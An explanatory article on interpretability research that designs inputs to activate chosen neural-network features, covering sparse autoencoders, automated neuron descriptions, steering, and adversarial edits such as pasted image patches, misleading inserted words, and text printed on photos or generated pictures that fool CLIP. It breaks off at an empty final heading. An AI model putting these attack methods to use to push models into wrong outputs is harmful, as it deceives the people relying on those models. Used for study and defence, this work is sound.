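# Designing inputs that activate a chosen feature in a neural network and elicit a target output

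## Features, descriptions and activating inputs

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a class label or the next word, by computing a long series of intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. A common method is to pick one unit inside the network, look at the inputs that make it respond, and give it a short description, for example "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". If the description is right, the unit should also respond to a new sentence about the bridge, which anyone can check by writing one and running the network on it. Researchers design inputs like this to test descriptions, and also to make the network produce a particular result, called the target output, such as a wrong class label, a chosen word or a change in behaviour.

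### Neurons, activations and features

The smallest unit is the neuron. In its simplest form it takes a list of numbers x from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b (the bias), and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

f = max(0, w·x + b)

Here w is the list of weights, and w·x is the sum of each weight times its matching input. The result f is the neuron's activation, or how strongly it responds. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, the input x = (2, 1) gives 1.2 + 0.8 − 1, so the activation is 1.0. The input x = (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.3 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.3, which the formula replaces with 0, so the neuron stays inactive.

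For x of a given length, the activation is larger the more closely x points in the direction of w. The point (2, 1) has a length of about 2.24, and a point of the same length lying exactly along w, roughly (1.34, 1.79), gives an activation of 1.24. A designed input can therefore sometimes activate the feature more strongly than any example a researcher has collected. Beyond the first layer, however, a designer can't choose x directly. The designer chooses words or pixels, the earlier layers compute x from them, and possibly no sentence produces (1.34, 1.79).

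Neurons in many current language models have a more complicated formula and can also take negative values. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in one such model exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

The same arithmetic works when w doesn't belong to a neuron. The activations of a whole layer form a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and any direction in that space can serve as w. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, think of networks as representing properties of the input by such directions. They reserve the word "neuron" for the directions that the architecture singles out, for instance by applying the cut-off at zero to each coordinate separately. They also try out three definitions of "feature" without committing to any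 of them. As a working definition, a feature is a neuron, or a direction in a network's internal activations, that researchers treat as one unit that detects something.

An activating input is an image or text on which the feature's activation is above a stated threshold. In the example above, the point (2, 1) counts as activating with a threshold of 0.5 but not with 1.1. A language model computes a separate activation at every token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers also have to choose how to get a single value for a passage. They often take the highest activation, so one word can be enough to make the whole passage count as activating.

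### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This complicates the design of inputs, because "cat faces" would be a true description of that neuron but would omit the car fronts that also activate it.

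Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation they call superposition. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore store many more features than it has neurons, with a little interference between them, provided that few of the features are active at the same time. Each neuron would then help represent several features and look polysemantic.

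If that is right, the useful units are directions, and someone has to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard form. The first half, the encoder, computes one activation for each feature in the dictionary, with the same formula as the simple neuron:

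fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from those activations:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … 

where dᵢ is the direction that feature i contributes and c is a constant. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations x:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes activation, with a weight set by λ. This penalty drives most features to exactly zero on any given token, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse. The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by using tiny activations and very long directions. Each feature thus has two vectors. The encoder's wᵢ determines what activates the feature, and the decoder's dᵢ is what the feature adds to the reconstructed activations.

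Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The features an SAE learns also depend partly on chance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites an earlier result that about 70% of features differ between SAEs trained on the same model and data from different random starting points.

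Researchers now disagree about whether SAEs are necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that ordinary neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of SAEs. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that researchers misread their own classic examples of superposition. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, though the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations. The procedure for designing inputs is the same for a neuron and an SAE direction, so it doesn't depend on who is right.

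### How researchers write descriptions

The standard procedure for describing features in language models goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). It starts from a feature's top dataset examples, the inputs in a large collection on which the feature is most active. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, by Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), the OpenAI team ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with the activation written next to each token, and GPT-4 summarised the pattern in a short phrase. To score the phrase, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on excerpts it had not seen, and measured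 how well the predictions correlated with the real values.

The team did this for all 307,200 neurons. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, but a little over 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8.

Later work has kept the general method but changed the details. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) is typical of recent practice. GPT-4.1 described each feature from 40 top examples, each with 32 tokens of context, and another round of prompts tested whether the description could be used to distinguish activating sentences from others. Describing 540 features cost about $5, and scoring the descriptions cost about $45. Some researchers also include examples with weaker activations. *Circuit Insights* (2025) mentions a variant for polysemantic features that sorts strongly activating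 texts into five clusters and describes each cluster separately. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents that run experiments on a neuron before describing it.

### Why a description is a hypothesis

Any handful of examples fits many descriptions. If the top five excerpts all come from programs in one language, both "programming syntax" and the name of a particular library may fit them. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE feature that the public database Neuronpedia had listed as responding to coding syntax and elements of web development. A sentence about buttons in an HTML template, which matched that description well, gave an activation of 0. A sentence written to match a rival description, the core library of the programming language Dart, gave 135.54, well above the 80.589 that Neuronpedia listed as the feature's maximum.

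Top examples also come only from the high end of a feature's activation range. Templeton and colleagues found a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, but whose weaker activations included ones on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A summary of the top twenty texts would miss those other subjects.

A description's score can also depend on which activating examples happen to be sampled. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly described and scored the same SAE features, changing one part of the process at a time. They measured agreement as the share of the total variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, where 1 would be perfect. When they only reworded the descriptions, agreement for scores based on predicted activations was 0.86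 in one model and 0.93 in the other. When they drew a new random set of activating examples from the same corpus, agreement fell to about zero in both. The ten best-scoring features on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another. They tested whether scores are consistent, not whether any given description is true, but their results are a good reason not to treat a high score from a single run as conclusive.

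Testing a description on held-out text has limited value because that text usually comes from the same corpus. If two things always occur together there, a description that names the wrong one will predict activations just as well as one that names the right one. OpenAI acknowledged that its method's descriptions record a correlation, and that even high-scoring ones could fail on unfamiliar text. New inputs that contain only one of the two things can show which one activates the feature.

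Templeton and colleagues did this by hand with another feature in Claude, one that activated on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python program. To test whether the feature was specific to Python errors, they wrote the same mistake in C and Scheme, and it activated again. It did not activate on "rihgt" in an English sentence about street directions, which ruled out typos in general. Then they tried a division by zero, where nothing is misspelled, and the feature activated. They had to revise the description after each result and ended up with "a broad variety of errors in code", which they could not have inferred from the first example alone.

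### From active feature to changed output

Those tests show what activates the feature but, as Templeton and colleagues acknowledge, not that the feature affects what the model does. A designed input can produce a target output through a feature only if the input activates the feature and the active feature changes the output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature as having an input side, which is what activates it, and an output side, which is what it changes once active.

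The inputs that activate a feature can look quite different from the output it promotes. One feature activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and promotes the idea of war in the output. Phrases like "bidding war" and "trade war" connect the two, but someone who saw only the top dataset examples would not guess the effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that pushes a model towards the word "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the fourth Gospel's author. The neuron seems to respond to unrelated inputs but has a single effect on the output, which its automatically written description does not mention.

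*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* explains how an active neuron can affect the output. The neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running internal state, which later layers then process. The output may not change, because those layers may not use the addition or other features may outweigh it.

An input can activate a feature without the feature affecting the output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested neuron descriptions from Bills and colleagues. It examined whether each neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the described concept, and whether it plays a causal part in how the model handles that concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the study as showing that the neurons lacked causal influence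 on the concepts in their descriptions. Conversely, a feature may clearly affect the output even though no input in the dataset searched has ever activated it (a "dead" feature). A designed text can also produce the target output without involving the feature. For example, a prompt with many mentions of bridges will probably get a model to write about bridges whatever any one feature is doing.

Researchers test the second link alone by steering, which means changing a model's internal activations while it runs without changing the input. Clamping is a kind of steering that sets one feature to a fixed value. Clamping an SAE feature to a value v adds (v − fᵢ(x)) times its direction dᵢ to the model's activations. Templeton and colleagues clamped the code-error feature to three times its maximum while Claude read a correct program, and the model produced an error message for a bug that wasn't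 there. When they clamped the feature to a large negative value on a program that contained the bug, the model gave the output that the corrected program would have produced. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge.

If artificially amplifying a feature changes the output, that is strong evidence that the feature can affect the output. It is weaker evidence about inputs, because there may be no text that activates the feature at ten times its recorded maximum, and at the levels real texts do reach, the effect could be too small to notice. The right strength is also hard to choose, because too much amplification ruins the model's text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore run each test at several strengths.

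There are three ways to make an input that has the same effect. A person or a language model can write one from the feature's description. An experimenter can insert words or image patches that fit the description into an existing sentence or photograph. Or a program can search for an input using the network's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would raise or lower the feature's activation.

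## Edited images and sentences built from logical descriptions of neurons

Editing a photograph to activate a neuron requires a description of the neuron specific enough to show what to add. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, wrote descriptions as logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and used them to choose edits that would change a network's output. This was an early use of a neuron's description to predict the effect of editing an input, although another team had already pasted patches into photographs without using formulas.

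### Patches from the Activation Atlas

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into the classes of the ImageNet dataset. They ran a million images through it and recorded a layer's activations at one random position in each. They laid these out on a flat map with similar activations close together, divided the map into a grid and averaged the activations in each cell. For each average, they generated a picture that would produce roughly those activations and estimated which classes the activations supported.

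They then looked for cells that favoured one class over a similar one. Among those that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale", they found a picture that resembled the red stitching on a baseball. They guessed that the network used the same activations for the stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top class became "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it became "baseball". Another cell seemed to represent both steam locomotives and the metal air tanks that distinguish "scuba diver" from "snorkel". Adding noodles was less effective at changing the top class from "frying pan" to "wok".

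The team also tried ten patches on 1,000 training images. The patches changed the prediction to the intended class about 40% of the time, or about 50% when the team chose the best corner and size for each image. Because any patch might change the prediction by covering the original object, the team compared each one with a patch of random noise.

These patches depended on a person interpreting generated pictures, and nobody had scored how well those interpretations matched the network. Mu and Andreas replaced the person's interpretation with an automatic search that scores each description.

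### How the formulas are built and scored

For images, Mu and Andreas examined the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs labelled by type of scene. A convolutional neuron computes a separate activation at each position on a grid laid over the image, which gives a coarse map of where it responds. They enlarged that map to the size of the image and turned it into a binary mask, with 1 for pixels above a threshold and 0 for the rest. They set each neuron's threshold so that only 0.5% of all pixels exceeded it.

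The basic concepts came from a collection of scenes in which people had marked which pixels show what. It has 1,105 concepts, including types of scene, objects, parts of objects and colours, and each of them is also a mask. The score of a formula L for a neuron n is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two masks, counted over every pixel of every image:

IoU(n, L) = (pixels where the neuron is active and L is true) / (pixels where the neuron is active or L is true, or both)

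A score of 1 means the masks are identical, and 0 means they never overlap. Suppose the whole collection has eight pixels, the neuron is active on the first four, "river" covers only pixel 3, and "blue" covers pixels 5 and 6.

| Mask | Pixels 1 to 8 | In both | In either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | | | |
| water | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| water OR river | 1 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
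| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

Adding "river" gains a pixel on which the neuron is active, and excluding "blue" drops two on which it isn't. Pixel 4 stays unexplained.

IoU penalizes both descriptions that are too broad and those that are too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with a neuron that is active only on pets. The description "animal" has perfect recall (the share of the neuron's active inputs that a description covers). "Dog" has perfect precision (the share of the described inputs on which the neuron is active), but its IoU is only 0.67 because it omits cats.

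There are too many formulas to try them all. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, estimate that an exhaustive search in this setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. Mu and Andreas used beam search instead. They scored each concept on its own and kept the ten best, combined those with further concepts using AND, OR and NOT, kept the ten best results, and repeated this up to a maximum formula length. Beam search can miss a good formula if the shorter formulas it is built from score poorly. La Rosa and Gilpin devised a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula under the usual restrictions. They found that when concepts overlapped, 10–40% of beam-search results were worse than the best formula.

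Mu and Andreas show in a diagram of the search that "water" alone scored 0.14 for neuron 483 and "river" scored 0.08. "Water OR river" scored 0.15, and adding "AND NOT blue" raised the score to 0.16. Even that score is low, since it means the formula and the neuron agree on about a sixth of the pixels that either one covers. Low scores were typical of the layer, where the average was 0.059 with one concept per neuron, the limit in an earlier method called Network Dissection, and 0.099 with up to ten.

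The longer formulas did correct some labels. One neuron that Network Dissection would label "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Mu and Andreas also read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged 31% of them polysemantic.

### From a formula to a new prediction

The layer they examined feeds directly into the output, so they could read off how much each neuron counts towards each class. The network computes a score for class c from the neurons' activations h, averaged over the image:

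s_c = b_c + Σₙ w_{c,n} hₙ

The network predicts the class with the highest score. If the weight w_{c,n} is large and positive, activating neuron n raises the score of class c. Mu and Andreas picked a class, found the neurons with the largest weights to it, and read their formulas. Many made sense, such as those describing houses and staircases for "fire escape". They looked for formulas that didn't make sense, because an object that activates the neuron but is unrelated to the class should push the network towards a mistake.

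Mu and Andreas edited existing photographs by hand, rather than generating whole images from neuron descriptions as later researchers did. They showed each edited picture to ResNet-18 and three other networks trained on Places365. All four had correctly classified the originals as the scenes in the left-hand column.

| Original | Edit | Neuron's formula | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 |
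|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| swimming hole | water made blue | (water OR river) AND NOT blue | grotto | grotto | grotto | hot spring |
| corridor | igloo added | martial arts gym OR ice OR fountain | clean room | alcove | igloo | corridor |
| street | cradle added | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape | fire escape | street | cradle | fire escape |
| forest path | laundry machines added | washer OR laundromat OR viaduct | viaduct | viaduct | viaduct | laundromat |

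In the last three rows, the edit was meant to activate a neuron with a large weight to the class that ResNet-18 then predicted. The cradle is the easiest to understand. Mu and Andreas think the neuron responds to vertical rails, which cradles and fire escapes both have. Their list of concepts doesn't include vertical rails.

The swimming-hole edit was meant to do the opposite. Neuron 483 supports "swimming hole", so blue water should deactivate it and lower that class's score. The formula predicts this drop, but not that the network will choose "grotto" instead. The edit depends entirely on the "NOT blue" condition, which improved the formula's score by only 0.01.

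### Inserted words

Mu and Andreas applied the same method to natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Their model, a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word, was trained on the 570,000 sentence pairs of the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI).

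The analysis covered the 1,024 neurons in the last hidden layer and used 10,000 sentence pairs in place of pixels. A neuron's mask was 1 for each pair on which its activation was above zero. Most of the basic concepts were the presence of a part of speech or a common word in the premise or in the hypothesis. An extra operator, NEIGHBORS, stood for the five words closest in meaning to a given word.

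One neuron's formula was essentially that the hypothesis contains "nobody", with a few exclusions, and its IoU of 0.465 was much higher than those of the image neurons. Its weights were 0.047 to "contradiction" and −0.117 to "entailment". Mu and Andreas took the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" and changed the hypothesis from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The correct answer changes from entailment to neutral, because the premise leaves open whether anyone else is cooking, but the model's answer changed from entailment to contradiction. The same thing happened when they activated a neuron that responds to couches and being indoors by adding "near a couch" to a hypothesis about five women sitting around a table.

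Mu and Andreas's two other sentence edits did not change the prediction. In one example, the hypothesis was that a woman is sitting down, which activates a neuron for "sitting" that favours contradiction. They deleted the part of the premise that had the woman reaching into a golf hole, which made the right answer neutral, but the model still predicted contradiction. In the other, they moved two people from a station to a pool, and the model still predicted that the people were inside. These mistakes fit the formulas, but a model that ignored the edited words would make them too, so they are weaker evidence than a changed prediction.

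### Whether the described neuron caused the change

Like a prompt with many mentions of bridges, a pasted object can change the output without involving the described neuron. It alters many neurons at once, so the score of class c changes by

Δs_c = Σₙ w_{c,n} Δhₙ

and the described neuron contributes only one term of that sum. If the inserted object or word tends to appear with the class in the training data, other neurons have probably learned the association as well. The prediction would then change even if the formula were wrong about this neuron.

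The "nobody" example is especially open to this objection. According to *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), the people who wrote the SNLI sentences often contradicted a premise in stock ways, so words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" strongly indicate contradiction. Such habits are enough to classify about two thirds of the corpus correctly. Anyone who knew this could have written "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" without examining any neurons. The formula may still be right, since the neuron could be one of the places where the model stores this pattern, but the changed answer is only weak evidence for it.

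For their noodle example, Carter and colleagues similarly suspected that the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans. Baseballs and sharks, or laundry machines and viaducts, are better evidence because the objects in each pair probably rarely appear in the same photograph. But the visual resemblance between them could still affect neurons other than the one described.

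The results for the other three networks are some evidence of which edits depended on ResNet-18's own neurons. Blue water moved all four networks away from "swimming hole", which Mu and Andreas attribute to a bias in the training photographs that every network learned. If so, the edit might well have worked without neuron 483. The igloo produced "clean room" only in ResNet-18, which they consider a quirk of that model. This result fits better with an explanation based on one of ResNet-18's neurons, but it comes from a single photograph.

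Two measurements would separate the explanations. The first is the neuron's activation before and after the edit, which tests the formula directly. If an igloo leaves the neuron inactive, that counts against the description, whatever the network predicts. The second is the network's prediction on the edited input with that neuron clamped to its original activation. If the prediction goes back to "corridor", the change needed the neuron, and if it stays at "clean room", the other neurons were enough. Because this layer feeds straight into the class scores, the second test only requires subtracting w_{c,n} Δhₙ from each score. Mu and Andreas report neither measurement for their edited examples, and they caution against treating such explanations as causal proof.

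It would also help to paste in objects of the same size that don't satisfy the formula. If they changed the prediction just as often, the formula would have added nothing. Mu and Andreas varied only the size and position of their patches. When a patch was too small, the network usually still predicted the original class. Otherwise, the igloo produced the intended prediction quite reliably and the cradle less reliably. The noise patches in the Activation Atlas experiment control for covering up the original object, but not for an association between the pasted object and the class.

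*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) compares patches found by an automated search with patches cut from photographs of the target class. The search program first makes artificial patches that fool an ImageNet classifier, then looks through about 265,000 natural images for ones that produce similar activations in the classifier. It excludes images that the classifier associates with the target class. Of the 50,000 natural patches it selected for pairs of easily confused classes, 6.9% worked on at least half of the photographs tested. Of the patches cut from the middle of photographs of the target class, 10.4% succeeded. Pasting in a piece of the target class was thus more effective than a search guided by the network's activations, so a success rate for such a search is hard to interpret without that baseline.

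Mu and Andreas report no success rate, only four photographs and four sentence pairs that they chose themselves. In the published NeurIPS reviews of their paper, *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), one reviewer found the examples "tantalizing" but didn't know what to make of them without large-scale measurements. Casper and colleagues did measure on a large scale. Their program found working patches for all nine earlier copy-paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of. It had much less success with unrelated classes. When they tried to make the classifier mistake clothing for vehicles, street signs or traffic lights, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the photographs.

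## Generated images that exploit the several meanings of a CLIP neuron

Mu and Andreas chose every edit by hand, so they had only a few examples. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, automated the process and generated whole pictures instead of editing photographs. They relied on neurons being polysemantic. For example, if one neuron supports both yachts and convertibles, a picture of a yacht might push the model towards "automobile" even though the picture contains no car.

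### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector in the same space. OpenAI trained the two together on images from the internet and their captions, so that an image and its own caption end up pointing in similar directions. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

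sim(I, t) = M_image(I)·M_text(t) / (‖M_image(I)‖ ‖M_text(t)‖)

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. To classify a picture, a user writes a sentence for each option, such as "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a deer", and CLIP predicts the class whose sentence is most similar to the image. CLIP represents images and text in the same vector space, so a researcher who can express a neuron's contribution as a vector in that space can compare it directly with words.

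### Written words as activating inputs

The first designed inputs for CLIP neurons were written words. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responds to spiders, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and an image of the word "spider". OpenAI also describes a "finance neuron" that responds to piggy banks and a row of dollar signs.

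Goh and colleagues printed a short text at eight fixed places on ImageNet photographs to see whether it could change the output. When they printed "pizza" on a picture of a chihuahua, the probability of "pizza" rose to 83.7% and that of "Chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%. They tested several texts on 1,000 photographs each, using a simple classifier trained on CLIP's activations. The text changed only 7–8% of the pixels.

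| Written text | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The team found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for neurons that are sensitive to particular texts. They found "shark" and "pizza" by trying out the names of ImageNet classes, which requires no knowledge of neurons. "Trash" is so close in meaning to "waste container" that its success isn't much evidence about a neuron either. The dollar signs are a better example, since they don't name the target. Researchers are still studying defences against such attacks. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) lists some that retrain the model on artificial examples or add a learned token before the class name, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time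 Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes an attempt to suppress the parts of CLIP that make the attacks work, while the model runs.

Goh and colleagues also judged 18% of 50 sampled neurons to be polysemantic. Some of CLIP's polysemantic neurons respond to things that seem to be linked only by spelling. For example, one responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

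### A neuron's effect through later attention heads

To find such overlaps automatically, Gandelsman and colleagues needed to know what each neuron contributes to CLIP's output. They studied ViT-B-32, a 12-layer version of the image encoder. It cuts the picture into patches and keeps a vector, or token, for each patch, plus a "class token" whose final value becomes the vector for the whole image. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and neurons, which process each token separately.

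The two obvious ways to measure a neuron's effect don't work well in CLIP. The first measures what the neuron adds directly to the class token, but this contribution is almost the same for every image. The second replaces the neuron's activation with its average and measures how the output changes. This misses much of the neuron's effect because many neurons store the same information, and other neurons can compensate for the change.

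Gandelsman and colleagues instead measured what they call the second-order effect. A neuron adds something to the tokens, later attention heads carry it to the class token, and from there it goes straight to the output. For neuron n and image I, the effect is

φₙ(I) = Σ_h Σ_i pᵢ(I) a_{h,i}(I) (P V_h wₙ)

where h runs over all the attention heads in later layers and i over the tokens. The first two factors are numbers that depend on the picture: pᵢ is the neuron's activation at token i, and a_{h,i} is how much of token i head h passes to the class token. The part in brackets is a vector that doesn't depend on the picture. It starts with wₙ, the vector that the neuron adds when it is active, then applies the head's own matrix V_h and the final projection P into the shared space. So each head contributes a fixed vector, and the picture determines only how much of it there is. (The formula here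 leaves out the model's normalization steps, which the team included in their experiments.)

As Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge, the formula ignores that a neuron can also change where later heads attend and affect later neurons.

Replacing the neurons' second-order effects with their averages over about 5,000 images reduced accuracy most in layers 8 to 10. Doing this to all the neurons in layer 9 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%, whereas replacing their overall indirect effects reduced it only to 52.3%. Each neuron's second-order effect is significant for fewer than 2% of images. Keeping the real effect for those images and using the average for the rest hardly changed accuracy.

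The other important finding is that a neuron's effect stays close to one direction:

φₙ(I) ≈ xₙ(I) rₙ + bₙ

Here rₙ is the direction along which the neuron's largest effects vary most, xₙ(I) is a number that depends on the image, and bₙ is a constant vector. The first formula doesn't guarantee that the effects vary along a single direction, because each head contributes its own vector. In layer 9, rₙ explains 48.2% of the variance in the effects, but accuracy barely falls when the approximation replaces the real effects, so the remaining variance seems to matter little for distinguishing ImageNet classes.

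The approximation is less accurate for versions of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) found that using one direction per neuron reduced accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, while using a separate direction for each pair of a neuron and an attention head caused no loss. For example, one neuron responded to butterflies in general, but its path through one head was specific to butterflies on clothing. Even these pairs were often polysemantic.

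### Splitting the direction into texts

Because rₙ is in the space that images and texts share, Gandelsman and colleagues could write it as a weighted sum of text vectors:

rₙ ≈ γ₁M_text(t₁) + γ₂M_text(t₂) + …

The texts came from a large pool, and at most 128 of them could have a nonzero weight. The algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, first picks the text whose vector best matches rₙ. It then picks the text that best matches what remains unexplained, readjusts all the weights and repeats. One pool contained the 30,000 most common English words. Another contained about 28,000 short image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the ImageNet classes.

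For example, with the pool of single words, the four leading texts for neuron 2914 in layer 9 are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", all with positive weights. With the pool of descriptions, the four leading texts are about a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a celebrity endorsing a brand and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. The pictures on which the neuron has its largest effects include cars and boats, which fits the vehicles in these lists. The bullmastiff is harder to explain, and no dog appears among the four leading words.

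With 128 texts per neuron, the reconstructed directions gave nearly the original accuracy on ImageNet. This shows that the sum approximates rₙ well, but not that the neuron detects each item in the list. An algorithm that can combine 128 texts from a pool of 30,000 can approximate many directions, and some of the texts may only correct for others. The list also describes only the neuron's effect on the output, so designing images from it assumes that a picture of a yacht will activate a neuron that pushes towards "yacht".

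### From a pair of classes to a picture

The design starts with a true class c₁, which the picture should show, and a target class c₂, which CLIP should wrongly predict. The difference between the two class sentences gives a direction:

v = M_text(c₂) − M_text(c₁)

If both text vectors have length 1, CLIP prefers the target exactly when the image's vector has a positive product with v. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore looked in layers 8 to 10 for the 100 neurons whose directions rₙ had the largest products with v, ignoring the sign. They then gave every word j in the pool a score:

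wⱼ = Σₙ γ_{j,n} (v·rₙ)

Suppose there are only two neurons. The first has a product of 0.5 with v and gives "yacht" a weight of 0.4, and the second has a product of −0.2 and a weight of −0.3. The score for "yacht" is 0.5 × 0.4 + (−0.2) × (−0.3) = 0.26. The second neuron also raises the score because it pushes away from both the target and "yacht".

After removing synonyms of the target with an automatic filter, the team gave the 25 highest-scoring words to a language model, LLaMA 3, and asked for 50 short image descriptions. Each description had to include the true class and as many of the listed words as possible, use almost no other words, and avoid the target and anything similar to it. The team also told the model to turn names into something visible, and gave the example of showing "Paris" as the Eiffel Tower in the background or as a sign with the word on it.

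The team discarded descriptions that named the target, chose ten of the rest at random and used the image generator DeepFloyd IF to make ten pictures from each. They then removed by hand any picture that contained the target or lacked the true class, and ran CLIP on the others with only the true class and the target as options. They did this three times for each of five pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes.

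One baseline repeated the process with 100 random neurons, and another with word lists computed from the neurons' indirect effects. A third used no neurons and took the words whose text vectors were most similar to v. The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that CLIP assigned to the target class, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

| True class → target | Second-order effects | Indirect effects | Random neurons | Similar words |
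|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse → automobile | 5.3 ± 1.9 | 2.8 ± 3.7 | 1.0 ± 1.4 | 1.0 ± 1.4 |
| dog → deer | 22.7 ± 0.5 | 6.3 ± 4.8 | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 3.3 ± 0.9 |
| bird → frog | 8.0 ± 4.5 | 1.0 ± 1.4 | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 5.0 ± 2.9 |
| ship → truck | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ship → automobile | 7.0 ± 4.5 | 0 | 1.3 ± 1.9 | 1.3 ± 0.9 |

The second-order method did best on every pair. Its average success rate over the five pairs was about 10%, compared with about 2% for similar words, 2% for indirect effects and 0.6% for random neurons. The dogs and deer pair raises that average considerably; without it, the average is 6.5%. For the birds and frogs pair, the lead over similar words is small compared with the variation between runs.

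The only human check was to remove unsuitable pictures. Gandelsman and colleagues do not report how many they removed, or whether the person removing them knew which method had produced each picture. Nobody asked independent viewers what the pictures showed.

### What the success rate says about the descriptions

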